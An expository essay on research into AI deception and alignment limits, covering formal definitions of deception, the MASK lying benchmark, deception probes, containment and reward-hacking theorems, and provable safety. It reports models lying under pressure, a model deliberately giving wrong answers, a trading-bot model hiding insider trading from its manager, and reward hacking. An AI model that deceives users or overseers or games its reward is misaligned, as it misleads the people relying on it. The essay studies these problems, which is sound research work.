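An AI system that tells a user something false may be lying, mistaken or playing a role, and each calls for a different response from its developers. A common philosophical definition of deception is intentionally causing someone to have a false belief that you don't hold yourself, which distinguishes lying from the other two. *Honesty Is the Best Policy* (2023), by Francis Rhys Ward and colleagues, formalises this definition. It defines belief and intention in terms of behaviour, because neither can be observed directly in a neural network.

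Their setting is a structural causal game, which is a causal graph with three kinds of variables: chance events, the agents' decisions and the agents' payoffs. Each agent chooses a policy to maximize its expected payoff. Given the chance events and the policies, every variable has a definite value, so a researcher can change one of them and work out what would have happened instead. A signaller S deceives a target T about a proposition φ if

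1. S intentionally causes T's decision,
2. T believes φ, and φ is false, and
3. S does not believe φ.

An agent believes φ if it acts as though it had observed that φ is true, and would have acted differently if it had observed that φ is false. It intends an outcome if it would be content to switch to some other policy if that outcome were guaranteed anyway.

### A weak army that defends

*Experiments with Detecting and Mitigating AI Deception* (Sahbane, Ward and Åslund, 2023) applies the definition to a small war game between two players, S and T. S is strong with probability 0.9 and weak otherwise. S knows which, but T doesn't. S either defends or retreats, and T sees this before deciding whether to attack. S gets 2 points if T doesn't attack, plus 1 point for defending if strong or retreating if weak. T gets 1 point for attacking a weak S or not attacking a strong one.

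Suppose T attacks only when S retreats. S then does best by always defending. This is a Nash equilibrium, meaning that neither side can gain by changing its own policy alone. S's expected payoffs are

always defend: 0.9 · 3 + 0.1 · 2 = 2.9

defend only when strong: 0.9 · 3 + 0.1 · 1 = 2.8

defend only when strong, if T never attacked: 0.9 · 3 + 0.1 · 3 = 3.0

Now take the case where S is weak and defends:

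- S intends T's decision not to attack. The honest policy in the second line is worse for S by 0.1, but it would be better by 0.1 if T were certain not to attack.
- T believes that S is strong, which is false. T holds off, as it would if it had seen that S was strong, and it would have attacked if it had seen that S was weak.
- S does not believe that it is strong, because it would have defended either way.

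All three clauses hold, so S deceives T. The third holds, oddly, because S's policy ignores its observation that it is weak, which means that by the behavioural test S believes neither that it is strong nor that it is weak. The definition therefore doesn't require a deceiver to know the truth.

### Choices that change the verdict

The test for intention compares S's policy with a reference policy chosen by the modeller. Suppose the reference policy is to retreat always. Even if T never attacked, always retreating would be worth only 0.9 · 2 + 0.1 · 3 = 2.1 to S, so S would still prefer to defend. T's restraint is then no longer a sufficient reason for S's policy, so S no longer counts as deceiving T, although both behave as before.

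*The Reasons that Agents Act* (Ward, MacDermott and colleagues, 2024), a follow-up on intention, handles such cases by letting an outcome be one of several reasons for an action. Someone may give to charity to help people, to impress friends and to save tax, even if no single benefit would have been enough. In the war game, S also defends to gain the point it gets, when strong, for an action that suits its type. If that part of its payoff and T's restraint were both guaranteed, always retreating would also be worth 2.9. Neither guarantee is enough alone, so S again intends T's restraint.

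The treatment of belief is harder to repair. In equilibrium T knows that S always defends, so T learns nothing from seeing S defend. Both before and after, T correctly thinks S is 90% likely to be strong. If the modeller represents T's belief as a probability, S has hidden its type but hasn't given T a false belief. T has a false belief only because the definition treats a sensible bet at 90% probability as an outright belief that S is strong.

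The clauses also differ from the English sentence, in which the deceiver intentionally causes the false belief. In the first clause, as Sahbane and colleagues state it, S intentionally causes T's *decision*, and no clause requires S to have caused the belief. Suppose a shop offers a customer a discount so that she will buy a lamp today. She has misread a sign and thinks the shop is closing down tomorrow; otherwise she would have waited. The shop would have offered the discount whether or not she believed this.

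If a customer buys something partly because she wrongly believes a shop is closing down, the shop can meet all three clauses of the definition without having caused her mistake. It intends the purchase, her false belief affects her decision, and its behaviour doesn't depend on whether it is closing down. The definition therefore counts this as deception. A further clause linking the deceiver's action to the false belief would fix this. Without it, a proof about the formal notion may not be a proof about deception in the ordinary sense, which is the kind of slippage Romer complained about.

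### Experiments with the definition

Sahbane and colleagues trained S in the war game and in a betting game, keeping T's policy fixed. In the betting game, S sees a number from 0 to 2 and sends a message, and T bets on the number. S usually gains when T is right, but 10% of the time it would gain more if T bet on the next number up (or 0 if the number is 2). They compared ordinary training with two safeguards. Path-specific objectives remove S's influence on T from the graph during training, so S has nothing to gain by misleading T. Shielding rejects any candidate policy that meets the definition of deception.

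| Training | War game | Betting game |
|---|---|---|
| No safeguard | Deceptive | Deceptive |
| Path-specific objectives | Best honest policy | Learns nothing useful |
| Shielding | Best honest policy | Best honest policy |

Path-specific objectives fail in the betting game because S can earn points only by influencing T. The same safeguard would stop an assistant from learning to teach or persuade anyone.

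The shield applies the definition directly, so it is the clearest case of something built from it. It has to check every possible chance event (two in the war game and six in the betting game), and it needs a reference policy already known to be safe. Sahbane and colleagues acknowledge both limits and call the work a proof of concept. But a cruder rule, "reject any policy whose signal doesn't match the truth", would have selected the same two honest policies. The definition's intention clause would matter in a game where S sometimes sends a false signal for an innocent reason, and neither game is like that.

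The follow-up defines intention more carefully. An agent that follows policy π intends the outcomes O if there is another policy π′ such that

E[U under π] ≤ E[U under π′, with O fixed as π would have left it]

and fixing any less would not be enough. In one example, Bob burns down his garage for the insurance money and destroys Alice's car as well. If the money were guaranteed he would no longer want the fire, so he intends to get the money. A guarantee that the car would be destroyed anyway wouldn't change his mind, so he doesn't intend to destroy it.

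This version requires knowing what the agent wants and believes. For a system whose goals are unknown, Ward and colleagues propose a behavioural test that guarantees an outcome and checks whether the system changes its policy. They prove that the two versions agree if the system responds optimally to every possible change and changes its policy only when it gains from it. No trained network is known to meet these conditions, though they argue that GPT-4 comes close enough.

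Applied to Langosco's coin game, the test implies that the agent that ran past the coin didn't intend to get it, while an agent trained with coins in many places did. These conclusions are sensible, but they only restate what the researchers had already learned by moving the coin.

The tests on GPT-4 are single conversations. In one, GPT-4 was told to make the user say "banana". It dropped hints until the user said it, and kept hinting if the user said "apple" instead. The test correctly identifies "banana" as the intended outcome. In another, GPT-4 translated French instructions for making the explosive C-4, but refused when the user added, "I already know how to make C-4". According to the test, GPT-4 had therefore intended to teach the user to make explosives.

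Ward and colleagues suggest two explanations. The model may not have recognized what the instructions were for until the user named the explosive, in which case it didn't intend to teach anyone to make it. Or it may have known all along, and the extra sentence shifted the balance between being helpful and being harmless. The word may also have simply triggered a trained refusal. The behavioural test was meant to work without researchers knowing what a model believes, but they can't interpret this result without knowing that. The test depends on the assumption that the researcher's causal graph matches the model's own.

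### Definitions that researchers measure with

*AI Deception* (Park, Goldstein and colleagues, 2023) defines deception as systematically causing false beliefs in pursuit of something other than the truth. A system can meet this definition without having any beliefs itself. This suits the paper's survey of risks such as fraud and election tampering, because a fraud victim loses the same money whatever is going on inside the system.

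*The MASK Benchmark* (Ren, Agarwal et al., 2025) measures lying by comparing what a model says under pressure with what it says when asked neutrally. Each of its 1,500 examples concerns a checkable proposition, such as the US poverty rate in 2020. A pressure prompt gives the model a reason to misstate it, for instance by asking for a press statement. The model then gets the neutral question three times, and two related questions if the answer is yes or no. If its neutral answers are consistent, they count as its belief. Another language model extracts the claim from each answer, and a program compares the claims. The benchmark counts a statement as a lie if it contradicts the belief, but does not count evasive answers.

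Of the early-2025 models Ren and colleagues tested, Grok 2 lied in 63% of examples, GPT-4o in 44.5% and Claude 3.7 Sonnet in 26.6%. Models trained with more computing power were more accurate but tended to be less honest. In a sample of 150 examples, human labels agreed with the automated ones 86.4% of the time. When the researchers asked GPT-4o afterwards whether it had lied, its answers matched the benchmark's labels 83.6% of the time.

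Separating honesty from accuracy is an advance, because knowing more facts doesn't by itself raise a model's honesty score. But Ren and colleagues define a lie as a statement that contradicts the speaker's belief and that the speaker intends someone to accept as true. They write that they built intent into the examples and did not check for it. The intent condition guided their choice of examples, but it is decorative in the scoring, because the scores would be the same without it.

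### Three verdicts on a role play

In one MASK prompt, the model plays a secret service agent guarding classified material under the White House. Only the agent knows that an incident has occurred, and the President asks whether everything is secure. Gemini 2.5 Pro answered in the style of a novel, describing its posture and steady voice, and assured the President that everything was secure.

MASK's rule classes this as a lie because the answer contradicts facts in the prompt. *Depth-Wise Activation Steering for Honest Language Models* (2025) notes in its summary of the prompt types that the benchmark has no neutral question for prompts of this kind. By Park and colleagues' definition, the answer probably isn't deception, since the person who wrote the prompt knows what happened and nobody else sees the answer. Under the 2023 definition, whether it is deception depends on who T is. The agent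 may well deceive the President if the modeller includes him in the graph, but if T is the person at the keyboard, T has no false belief.

The definitions disagree about other cases too.

| Case | 2023 definition | Park and colleagues | MASK's scoring rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| Secret agent reassures the President | Depends on who T is | Probably not deception | Lie |
| Model agrees with a user's mistake but gives the right answer when asked neutrally | Deception only if it would stop agreeing once the user's approval was guaranteed | Deception, if it does this systematically to please people | Lie |
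| Model repeats a misconception from its training data in every context | Not deception, because the model believes it | Deception only if the error serves some other end | Not a lie |

The second row is the most useful for comparing the three definitions, because the 2023 definition requires an experiment that the other two don't. Researchers would have to guarantee the user's approval and see whether the model still agrees. If it does, agreement may be a habit rather than a means of winning approval.

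### The shortage of labelled examples

Disagreements like these are a practical problem for building deception detectors. A common kind of detector is a probe, a simple classifier that takes a model's internal activity as input. To test a probe, researchers need examples that are definitely deceptive and others that are definitely honest. Smith, Chughtai and Nanda (2025) argue in *Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs* that such examples don't yet exist for strategic deception, in which a system tries to give someone a false belief to achieve a goal.

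Some apparent deception may be a reflex. A model that researchers have trained to give wrong answers to anyone called Alice is probably not trying to make Alice believe anything. In other cases the model may be playing a role. When Smith and colleagues showed several Google models prompts from MASK and from real applications, most of the models judged the MASK prompts much less plausible. Gemini 2.5 Pro often guessed that an AI safety researcher had written the MASK prompts, though Smith and colleagues point out that being asked may have made the model suspicious.

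A prompt can also change what a model believes. Gemini was told in a prompt that it was Qwen, a different company's model, and it was then very hard to get Gemini to say otherwise. Someone who compared its answers with and without the prompt would label its claim to be Qwen a lie, but Gemini may have believed the prompt.

Another of their examples seemed like a good way to provoke a lie, but the results were ambiguous. A user asks a multiple-choice question about viruses, says that the right answer will help to make a bioweapon, and demands a single letter. Gemma 3 27B often gave a wrong letter, but then added that it was deliberately trying to disrupt the user's plan. A model trying to mislead the user would be unlikely to say so, although a weaker model might try to deceive and be bad at hiding it.

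Reading a model's written reasoning helps identify deception when the reasoning includes a plan to deceive. But a detector tested only on such cases may have learned to recognize the written plan, and could miss deception without one. Fine-tuning a model to hold a known false belief doesn't solve the problem either, because researchers still have to check that the model holds the belief.

Work from 2026 supports much of this. In *Did you lie?*, Cooney, Africa and Irving (2026) built 13 models with hidden beliefs, which they verified in the models' written reasoning and on further tasks. They tested four detectors on these models and on 31 others prompted to lie. Detection of prompted lies improved as models became more capable, but they concluded that current detectors can't support confident claims about what a model believes. *Stress-Testing LLM Lie Detectors* (2026) tested eight earlier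 probes. Many failed on role play, and each failed at least one of three tests for misleading cues. The paper also presents a new probe that passed these tests, so role play may be less of an obstacle to detecting falsehoods than to detecting intent.

Shkolnikov (2026), in *From Deceptive Outputs to Deceptive Mechanisms*, gives an example of why outputs alone are not enough to establish deception. A machine tosses one coin to decide whether it will trade on inside information and another to decide whether it will admit doing so. A quarter of the time it announces that it will trade and won't admit it, which looks like a plan to deceive, but the two tosses are independent. He proposes comparing false denials of a trade, which protect the model's gains, with false confessions, which gain it nothing. If a model favours only the false denials, that is evidence that the benefit of misleading someone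 affects what it says. He adds that even this wouldn't show that the model came up with the aim itself, since the prompt or the training data may have supplied it.

### What the formal definition has contributed

The shield is the only detector described here that came from the 2023 definition, and a simpler rule would have served the same purpose. Path-specific objectives date from 2022, before the definition. Smith and colleagues cite *Honesty Is the Best Policy* alongside other work for a one-sentence account of deception, but use none of its mathematics.

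Recent probes use more practical labelling rules. In *Audits Need Access, Data, and Compute. But How Much?* (2026), a reply counts as a lie if the model was prompted to deceive and got wrong a statement that it otherwise gets right. *Telling FIBS* (2026) has judges rate each statement as truthful, untruthful, ambiguous or unverifiable. *Evaluating & Reducing Deceptive Dialogue From Language Models with Multi-turn RL* (2025) introduces a measure called belief misalignment, reports that it matches human judgements of deception better than four earlier measures, and uses it as a training signal to reduce deception. None of these methods needs a causal game, and no forecast about AI systems appears to depend on one.

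Defenders can reply that a definition can be useful without predicting anything. To apply this one, researchers have to specify the target, the false proposition and the alternative policy, which can expose a flaw in an experiment before it begins. For example, in a test by Jérémy Scheurer and colleagues, GPT-4 plays a trading bot that acts on an insider tip and hides this from its manager. The manager is fictional and the person who wrote the prompt knows everything, so a researcher who had to name the target, T, would notice at once that there is no real person to deceive. The intention clause also suggests a test that MASK lacks, in which researchers guarantee the outcome the lie is supposed to achieve and see whether the model still lies.

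This is a good defence of thinking in counterfactuals, but researchers have reached the same kind of test without the formal definition. Smith and colleagues took theirs from work on animals. A dog that only wants to play but whines at the door to be let out may have learned a trick, or it may be trying to fool its owner. If it keeps whining when its owner is obviously sceptical, it has probably just learned a trick.

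Defenders also say that the definition clarifies responsibility. Precision matters more here, because a regulator or court has to apply the same standard to different systems. Starace, Baumgaertner and Soule (2026) report in *Ethical Implications of Training Deceptive AI* that 39% of the 18 papers in their earlier review of deceptive algorithms in games gave no formal definition of deception. Yet their scheme for regulating such research assigns risk levels by what a system could do, not by what the researcher intends.

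Ward and colleagues' account of intention would also need an addition before a court could rely on it. It covers only outcomes that the agent wants, whereas the law can also treat almost certain side effects as intended. Under their definition, someone who blows up an airliner to collect the insurance on the plane does not intend to kill the passengers.

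## Impossibility theorems about alignment

Impossibility theorems are about what developers can't do, whereas most of the results so far describe what AI systems do. A typical paper proves that no procedure can perform some task in every case, and concludes that a safety aim, such as containing a dangerous AI, can't be achieved.

Whether an impossibility theorem's conclusion applies to a particular system depends on what "every" covers. Undecidability theorems resemble the claim that no single method works in every case, which leaves open whether some method works in a particular case. Two other well-known results, about human preferences and about imperfect reward functions, tell a developer more, because they resemble the claim that every case has a weakness, including the developer's own.

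### The halting problem and harmful programs

A problem is undecidable if no algorithm gives the right yes-or-no answer to every instance in finite time. The classic example is the halting problem: determining whether a given program, run on a given input, will eventually stop. Alan Turing proved in the 1930s that it is undecidable. If a perfect checker existed, someone could write a program that runs the checker on itself and then does the opposite of what the checker predicts, so the checker would be wrong about that program.

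Rice's theorem generalizes this to any property that depends only on what a program computes, not on how its code is written. If some programs have the property and others don't, no algorithm can decide for every program whether it has it.

*Superintelligence cannot be contained* (Alfonseca, Cebrian and colleagues, 2016; published in a journal in 2021) applies the halting problem to dangerous AI. It describes a program that runs any other program T and then harms people if T stops. This program is harmful exactly when T stops, so an algorithm that could recognize every harmful program would also solve the halting problem, which no algorithm can do.

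Mathematicians don't know whether every even number above 2 is the sum of two primes. Suppose a program searches for an exception and launches a missile if it finds one. Anyone who could tell whether this program is harmful would have settled the question about primes, but a cautious operator can refuse to run it without knowing the answer.

Alfonseca and colleagues define containment so that a control strategy must stop a program that would do harm and allow it to run otherwise. Refusing to run a harmless program counts as a failure, so their theorem rules out containment without false alarms. The paper's title suggests that a superintelligence would escape whatever anyone did, which the theorem doesn't imply.

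### A short program with a safety proof

Consider a program that controls a drug pump:

- read the requested dose
- if it is more than 10 units, give 10
- otherwise, give the requested dose

A two-case proof shows that this program never gives more than 10 units for any of the infinitely many possible requests. Rice's theorem doesn't rule out such a proof, because it shows only that no general method can decide such a property for every program.

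The pump can even take its instructions from a program P that nobody understands:

- run P for at most 1,000 steps
- if it has returned a number from 0 to 10, give that dose
- otherwise, give nothing

No algorithm can decide for every P whether P would ever request more than 10 units. The pump is still safe in this respect, as long as P can't alter the code around it.

Melo, Máximo and colleagues (2025), in *Machines that halt resolve the undecidability of artificial intelligence alignment*, make a similar proposal for AI, in which a "judge" function checks each output and replaces any it rejects with a harmless one. They also point out that an ordinary neural network performs a fixed amount of computation and then stops. If its input has L bits, someone could in principle check all 2^L inputs, so its alignment is decidable once the judge function is specified. For a black-and-white image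 of 28 by 28 pixels, that means about 10^236 inputs, far too many to check.

Running a language model in a loop, as an agent, can remove the guarantee that it stops, but limiting the number of steps restores that guarantee. The title of Melo and colleagues' paper still overstates the result, since being able to decide whether a system is aligned doesn't make it aligned. They acknowledge this in an earlier version, *On the Undecidability of Artificial Intelligence Alignment* (2024), and also that the main practical difficulty is writing the judge.

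Alfonseca and colleagues reply that restricted classes of programs can't help with a superintelligence, because developers would write it in a general-purpose programming language and it would take the state of the world as input. The choice of language is a weak reason, since someone could write the pump program in the same language. A better reply is that engineers can verify particular programs, such as those for train scheduling, because they designed them to be verified, whereas training produces a general-purpose network without a proof for any of its parts. It is also easy to check whether a dose exceeds 10 units, but nobody has a reliable way to check whether an answer will help someone build a weapon. These difficulties are serious, but they come from how developers make these systems and how vague the requirements are, and undecidability adds little to them.

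Another version of the reply concerns systems that modify themselves. In *The Unverifiability of Artificial General Intelligence (AGI) Alignment, Static and Dynamic*, Gumbau Mezquita (2026) accepts that an algorithm can check one fixed, finite system at one moment, though perhaps not in a practical amount of time. He proves that no algorithm can tell, for every self-modifying system, whether its next change will preserve a safety property. According to his abstract, only a system whose behaviour has stopped changing can have a lasting certificate of safety, and any adequate supervisor of a general AI would have to be a general AI itself.

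The pump is a counterexample to both of Gumbau Mezquita's claims as he words them. P can rewrite itself forever, and a three-line supervisor still keeps every dose at or below 10 units. He counts shields like this supervisor as a sacrifice of generality. That makes his claims true, but only because "general" now means that a system can modify everything, including its safeguards. Developers can choose not to build such a system, although it may be hard to prevent a very capable system from modifying its safeguards.

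### From "undecidable" to "unattainable"

In *Neurodivergent influenceability in agentic AI as a contingent solution* (2026), Hernández-Espinosa, Abrahão and colleagues say that perfect alignment is "mathematically unattainable". They base this on the halting problem and Gödel's incompleteness theorem, under which any consistent formal system capable of basic arithmetic has statements it can neither prove nor refute.

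A proof that alignment is undecidable can't show that it is unattainable. Rice's theorem applies to a property only if at least one program has it, so anyone who uses it to show that alignment is undecidable has assumed that some programs are aligned. Gödel's theorem likewise implies that some systems may be safe even though their safety can't be proved in a given formal system.

The paper's experiments don't fill the gap. Hernández-Espinosa and colleagues had language models debate ten ethical questions and analysed 1,029 comments. Under pressure from contrarian participants, openly available models changed their opinions more often than proprietary models did. The researchers interpret this diversity as a source of resilience against harmful AI, but they measured shifts in opinion and sentiment, not whether harm was prevented. These measurements also don't depend on the halting problem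 being undecidable.

*On the Fundamental Impossibility of Hallucination Control in Large Language Models* (2025) is more careful. It compares its results with Gödel's explicitly as a historical analogy, and denies that they follow from his theorem or have the same scope.

### Why behaviour doesn't reveal preferences

Some developers would like an AI to learn what people want by watching what they do. *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents* (Armstrong and Mindermann, 2017) proves that observing behaviour alone isn't enough to do this. The paper models a person as a reward function R, which represents what she wants, and a planner p, which turns wants into behaviour and contains all her biases. An observer sees only the resulting behaviour, p(R).

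Suppose Ann always chooses tea over coffee. At least three explanations fit.

| How Ann chooses | Reward for tea | Reward for coffee | What an assistant should serve |
|---|---|---|---|
| Picks what she likes most | 1 | 0 | Tea |
| Picks what she likes least | −1 | 0 | Coffee |
| Always picks tea, whatever she likes | 0 | 0 | Either |

Watching her in other cafés won't help. For any planner p, define −p as the planner that treats every reward function as p would treat its negative. Then

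(−p)(−R) = p(R)

in every situation, so a rational person who wants R behaves exactly like an anti-rational person who wants the opposite. Armstrong and Mindermann assume that the observer already knows everything the person would do, so more data of the same kind can't solve the problem.

"Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents" argues that choosing the simplest explanation of an agent's behaviour may not identify its reward function. The paper measures simplicity by the length of the shortest program that produces an explanation, and shows that reversing both the planner and the reward function changes this length very little. A standard simplicity prior halves an explanation's probability for every extra bit, so even a small difference can matter. But the theorem doesn't establish which explanation is shorter, so the prior might favour the wrong one.

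Explanations like the one in the last row are a bigger problem. Any explanation has to reproduce the person's behaviour, and "she just does this" contains hardly anything else, so it is close to the shortest possible. A realistic explanation would also have to specify which of her actions are mistakes. If that takes 100 extra bits, the simplicity prior makes it 2^100 times less probable. Armstrong and Mindermann give reasons why the realistic explanation would be longer, such as cultural differences in what people consider rational, but they label this a conjecture, so they have proved only that simplicity can't be relied on to choose the right explanation, not that it will choose a wrong one.

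Few people would seriously suspect Ann of hating tea, so a more realistic case is a man who says he wants to quit smoking and then lights another cigarette. He may want to quit but lack self-control, or he may want to smoke and just be saying what people like to hear. His statements are behaviour too, so an AI can't learn how much weight to give them by recording more of them.

The designer has to supply what Armstrong and Mindermann call normative assumptions, such as that what people say after calm reflection counts for more than what they do out of habit. Developers who train a language model on human ratings already make one when they assume that a higher rating means a better answer. The theorem shows that such assumptions are unavoidable, which isn't obvious without the mathematics. Good ones may still be easy to find, since people often agree about what others want.

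### When a proxy reward goes wrong

Even if developers know what they want, the reward function they write is usually a proxy for it. In one example of what researchers call reward hacking, an AI playing a boat-racing game learned to go round in circles collecting power-ups instead of finishing the race.

Skalse, Howe and colleagues (2022), in *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking*, ask when a proxy is completely safe from it. Write J₁(π) for the expected true reward of a policy π, and J₂(π) for its expected proxy reward. The two reward functions are hackable if there are policies π and π′ such that

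J₁(π) < J₁(π′) and J₂(π) > J₂(π′)

In other words, the proxy prefers the policy that is actually worse.

One of their examples is a robot that can clean three rooms. The true value of cleaning the attic is 1, the bedroom 1.5 and the kitchen 2, but the proxy gives 1 point for each room. If the robot either always or never cleans each room, it has eight possible policies, and the proxy never ranks a worse one above a better one. This is because cleaning more rooms is always better, since even the two least valuable rooms are worth more together than the kitchen alone. If the kitchen were worth 3, the proxy would wrongly rank cleaning the attic and bedroom above cleaning only the kitchen.

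The result changes if the robot can act at random.

| Policy | Proxy reward | True reward |
|---|---|---|
| Clean only the kitchen | 1 | 2 |
| Clean the attic, and the bedroom half the time | 1.5 | 1.75 |

A proxy reward function is hackable if it can rank a worse policy above a better one. Skalse and colleagues prove that, over the set of all stochastic policies (those that can choose at random), two reward functions are unhackable only if they rank all policies the same way or one of them gives every policy the same value. Their abstract mentions only the second case, although a reward function and its double are clearly unhackable too.

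The reason is that expected reward is a weighted sum of how often the agent does each thing. Unless two sets of weights lead to the same ranking, some small change in these frequencies raises one sum and lowers the other, and random policies allow changes of any size. For example, cleaning the attic 11 percentage points more often and the kitchen 10 points less often raises the proxy reward by 0.01 and lowers the true reward by 0.09. Skalse and colleagues prove that a non-trivial unhackable proxy exists for any finite set of policies that don't all behave alike. Its ranking differs from the true one but never puts two policies in the opposite order.

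Restricting the agent to policies that score close to the maximum on the proxy doesn't remove hackability, but it can make it harmless. The cleaning robot's proxy and true reward are still a hackable pair, but cleaning all three rooms is the best policy under both. A policy within 0.1 of the maximum proxy reward loses at most 0.2 of the true reward, so a developer could safely optimize this proxy.

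Skalse and colleagues acknowledge that their definition is arguably too strict and that a hackable reward is far from guaranteed to be hacked. But they write that learned rewards are "almost certainly hackable, and so cannot be safely optimized". The cleaning robot example shows that hackability doesn't imply that a reward is unsafe to optimize.

A later definition is closer to what developers worry about. *Correlated Proxies* (Laidlaw et al., 2024) starts from a proxy that correlates with the true reward under some reference policy, and defines hacking as optimizing the proxy and getting less true reward than the reference policy does. If the robot's reference policy is to clean each room half the time, it earns a true reward of 2.25. Optimizing the proxy earns 4.5, so it isn't hacking. *Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking* (2025) uses the same definition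 to prove that its method of correcting a proxy rules out hacking under the theorem's conditions. Switching to a more realistic definition, which is a form of robustness analysis, turned a general impossibility into a problem that developers can sometimes solve.

### What each theorem covers

| Result | What "every" covers | What a designer can add |
|---|---|---|
| Alfonseca and colleagues | No one method recognizes harm in every program | A design that permits a proof, or a check that refuses doubtful cases |
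| Armstrong and Mindermann | Every pattern of behaviour fits conflicting preferences | Assumptions about how people make mistakes |
| Skalse and colleagues | Every non-trivial proxy that ranks policies differently misorders some pair, if all random policies count | Limits on the policies or on how hard training optimizes |

Armstrong and Mindermann's theorem holds up best, because it covers the behaviour of the actual people an AI would learn from. Skalse and colleagues' theorem also covers the proxy a developer has, at least in finite Markov decision processes, but the failure it guarantees may be tiny, or training may never find it. The undecidability result doesn't guarantee a failure in any particular system.

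Yao (2025), in *On the Mathematical Impossibility of Safe Universal Approximators*, claims to prove that every useful neural network must fail catastrophically. A universal approximator is a family of functions that can approximate any continuous function as closely as you like. Yao argues that neural networks can therefore approximate wildly unstable functions, and that useful ones must do so. But what a family of functions can approximate doesn't determine how each member behaves. Polynomials can also approximate any continuous function on an interval, however jagged, but x² is still smooth.

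To close this gap, Yao cites adversarial examples, which are inputs altered imperceptibly to change a network's answer, as evidence that real tasks are unstable. But the right answer usually stays the same after such a change, which suggests that the network is less stable than the task.

The formulas have problems as well. Yao treats the boundaries between a network's linear pieces as catastrophes, but the output of a standard network doesn't jump there. The function max(0, x), a common building block, has such a boundary at 0, and moving x from −0.01 to 0.01 changes the output only from 0 to 0.01. Another theorem gives an upper limit on the share of inputs that are safe from changes of size δ:

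safe share ≤ K · exp(−αC/δ^d)

Here C is the network's complexity, d is the number of input dimensions, and K and α are positive constants. As δ shrinks, this limit falls to zero, so almost no input would be safe from a tiny change. But for a continuous network with a bounded range of inputs, the share of safe inputs should rise to 100%. So the paper's proof is wrong, as well as its interpretation.

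Großmann (2026) makes a more cautious case in *AI Alignment Is Neither Solvable nor Sufficient*. He cites the undecidability results along with proofs that checking even simple properties of common neural networks can be computationally intractable. He concedes that these are worst-case results, which leave open whether restricted systems are hard to verify. But he argues that worst-case analysis is appropriate for general guarantees because they must hold in rare cases too. *Epistemic Norms for AI Safety and Alignment Research* (2026) similarly argues that alignment researchers must limit the worst outcomes and can't rely on good average performance.

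Both are right that a safety guarantee should cover every situation a system might face. But the undecidability theorems rule out a general method that works for every system someone might build, and a developer who wants a guarantee for one system doesn't need such a method, just as the drug pump's maker didn't.

Großmann's stronger argument is about scale. If a system fails once in a million uses and people use it 50 million times a day, it fails about 50 times a day, and copying or competition could spread the damage. Neither this argument nor his recommendation to invest now in monitoring AI's effects and making institutions more resilient depends on an impossibility theorem. The recommendation is reasonable as long as nobody has a guarantee of alignment today, whether or not one is possible.

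## Claims of provable safety

The drug pump has a safety proof because its designer wrote the program with one in mind. Some researchers want developers to build advanced AI the same way. Tegmark and Omohundro (2023), in *Provably safe systems*, argue that this is the only way to guarantee human control over an AI more capable than people. They propose that powerful hardware should run only programs proven to meet a specification, a formal statement of what a system must or must not do. DNA synthesizers, drones and chip factories would need similar proofs before they acted.

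The proposal doesn't require anyone to trust the AI that writes the proofs. No matter how capable the AI is, it can't prove a falsehood, and a small program can check every step with little compute.

Tegmark and Omohundro expect most of the approved programs to be ordinary code, because the inner workings of language models look too messy to verify. Neural networks would discover the algorithms, and other tools would turn them into code. In the talk *Provably Safe AI*, Tegmark describes a toy case in which a network learned to add numbers. An automated tool extracted its algorithm as Python code, and the researchers proved that the code adds any numbers correctly, including those outside the training data. The proof applies to the code, so it helps only someone who runs the code instead of the network.

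### The three parts of a guarantee

Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues (2024), in *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI*, offer a more general scheme. Tegmark and Omohundro are among the paper's 17 authors. A guarantee in this scheme has three parts:

- a world model, which describes mathematically how the AI's outputs affect the world
- a safety specification, which defines the acceptable effects
- a verifier, which produces evidence that the AI meets the specification in the world model

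Dalrymple and colleagues rank verifiers by the strength of the evidence they produce, which can be a proof or an upper limit on the probability of harm.

| Level | What the verifier provides |
|---|---|
| 0 | No quantitative guarantee |
| 1–3 | Tests, from improvised to standardized to randomized |
| 4–5 | An automated search for inputs that cause failures |
| 6–7 | A search that would reach every input if it ran forever |
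| 8 | A search with a known limit on what it has missed so far |
| 9 | A limit that the true probability of failure can't exceed, or a proof that it is zero |
| 10 | The same, with a proof short enough for people to read |

*Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* says that strong guarantees need level 8 or above, but its definition of guaranteed safe AI also includes "asymptotic" guarantees, which hold only in the limit. A search that would eventually find every failure may have found none by the time the system is deployed. Romer found the same weakness in Lucas and Moll's growth model.

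The paper has similar scales for the other two parts. The scale for world models runs from no model, through an opaque machine-learned simulator, to a model verified against the laws of physics. The highest level for specifications is a complete account of everything people might want. A flawless proof can therefore rely on a poor simulator, in which case its conclusion is guaranteed only for the simulator.

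### A proof for one small task

One of Dalrymple and colleagues' more tractable examples is translating old software into a safer programming language. Suppose the old program takes two sensor readings, a and b, and finds the number halfway between them:

- add a and b, and store the sum in one byte, which counts from 0 to 255 and then starts again at 0
- halve the sum, rounding down

An AI writes a new version:

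- subtract a from b
- halve the result, rounding down, and add a

The specification is that both programs return the same number for every permitted input. The world model consists of the rules of the two languages and an assumption about the readings, which is that they are whole numbers with 0 ≤ a ≤ b and a + b ≤ 255. The proof has two steps. First, since a + b is at most 255, the old program's sum never starts again at 0. Second,

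(a + b)/2 = (2a + (b − a))/2 = a + (b − a)/2

and because a is a whole number, rounding down changes both sides by the same amount. This covers all 16,512 permitted pairs without testing any of them.

Suppose a new sensor sends 100 and 200. The old program stores their sum, 300, as 44 and returns 22, while the new one returns 150. The proof is still correct, but its assumption about the readings is false, so the programs can disagree. The new answer is better, but the guarantee was that nothing would change, and other software may depend on the old answer.

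### What people have verified

The best-known verified program is seL4, a microkernel, which is the small core of an operating system that keeps other programs apart. Tegmark and Omohundro say that its creators needed "gargantuan effort" to write it and prove its properties. The effort appears to have been worthwhile, since Ammann reports in *Safeguarded AI* that seL4 and other verified components withstood sustained attacks by hired testers on real systems, including a manned helicopter. She adds that the effort of proving has historically scaled poorly with system size. Proofs about software also don't cover the hardware it runs on, and Dalrymple and colleagues note that attackers have broken into some verified systems by exploiting the hardware's physical properties.

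To verify a neural network, researchers prove something about its output for every input in some range. Suppose a tiny network takes a number x between 0 and 1 and computes

h₁ = max(0, x)

h₂ = max(0, 1 − x)

output = h₁ + h₂

and someone wants a proof that the output never exceeds 1.6. A quick method is to find the range of each part separately. Both h₁ and h₂ lie between 0 and 1, so the output is at most 2, which isn't good enough. Splitting the inputs in half helps. When x is at most ½, h₁ is at most ½ and h₂ at most 1, so the output is at most 1.5. When x is at least ½, the two swap places and the limit is again 1.5, which completes the proof. (The output is in fact always 1.)

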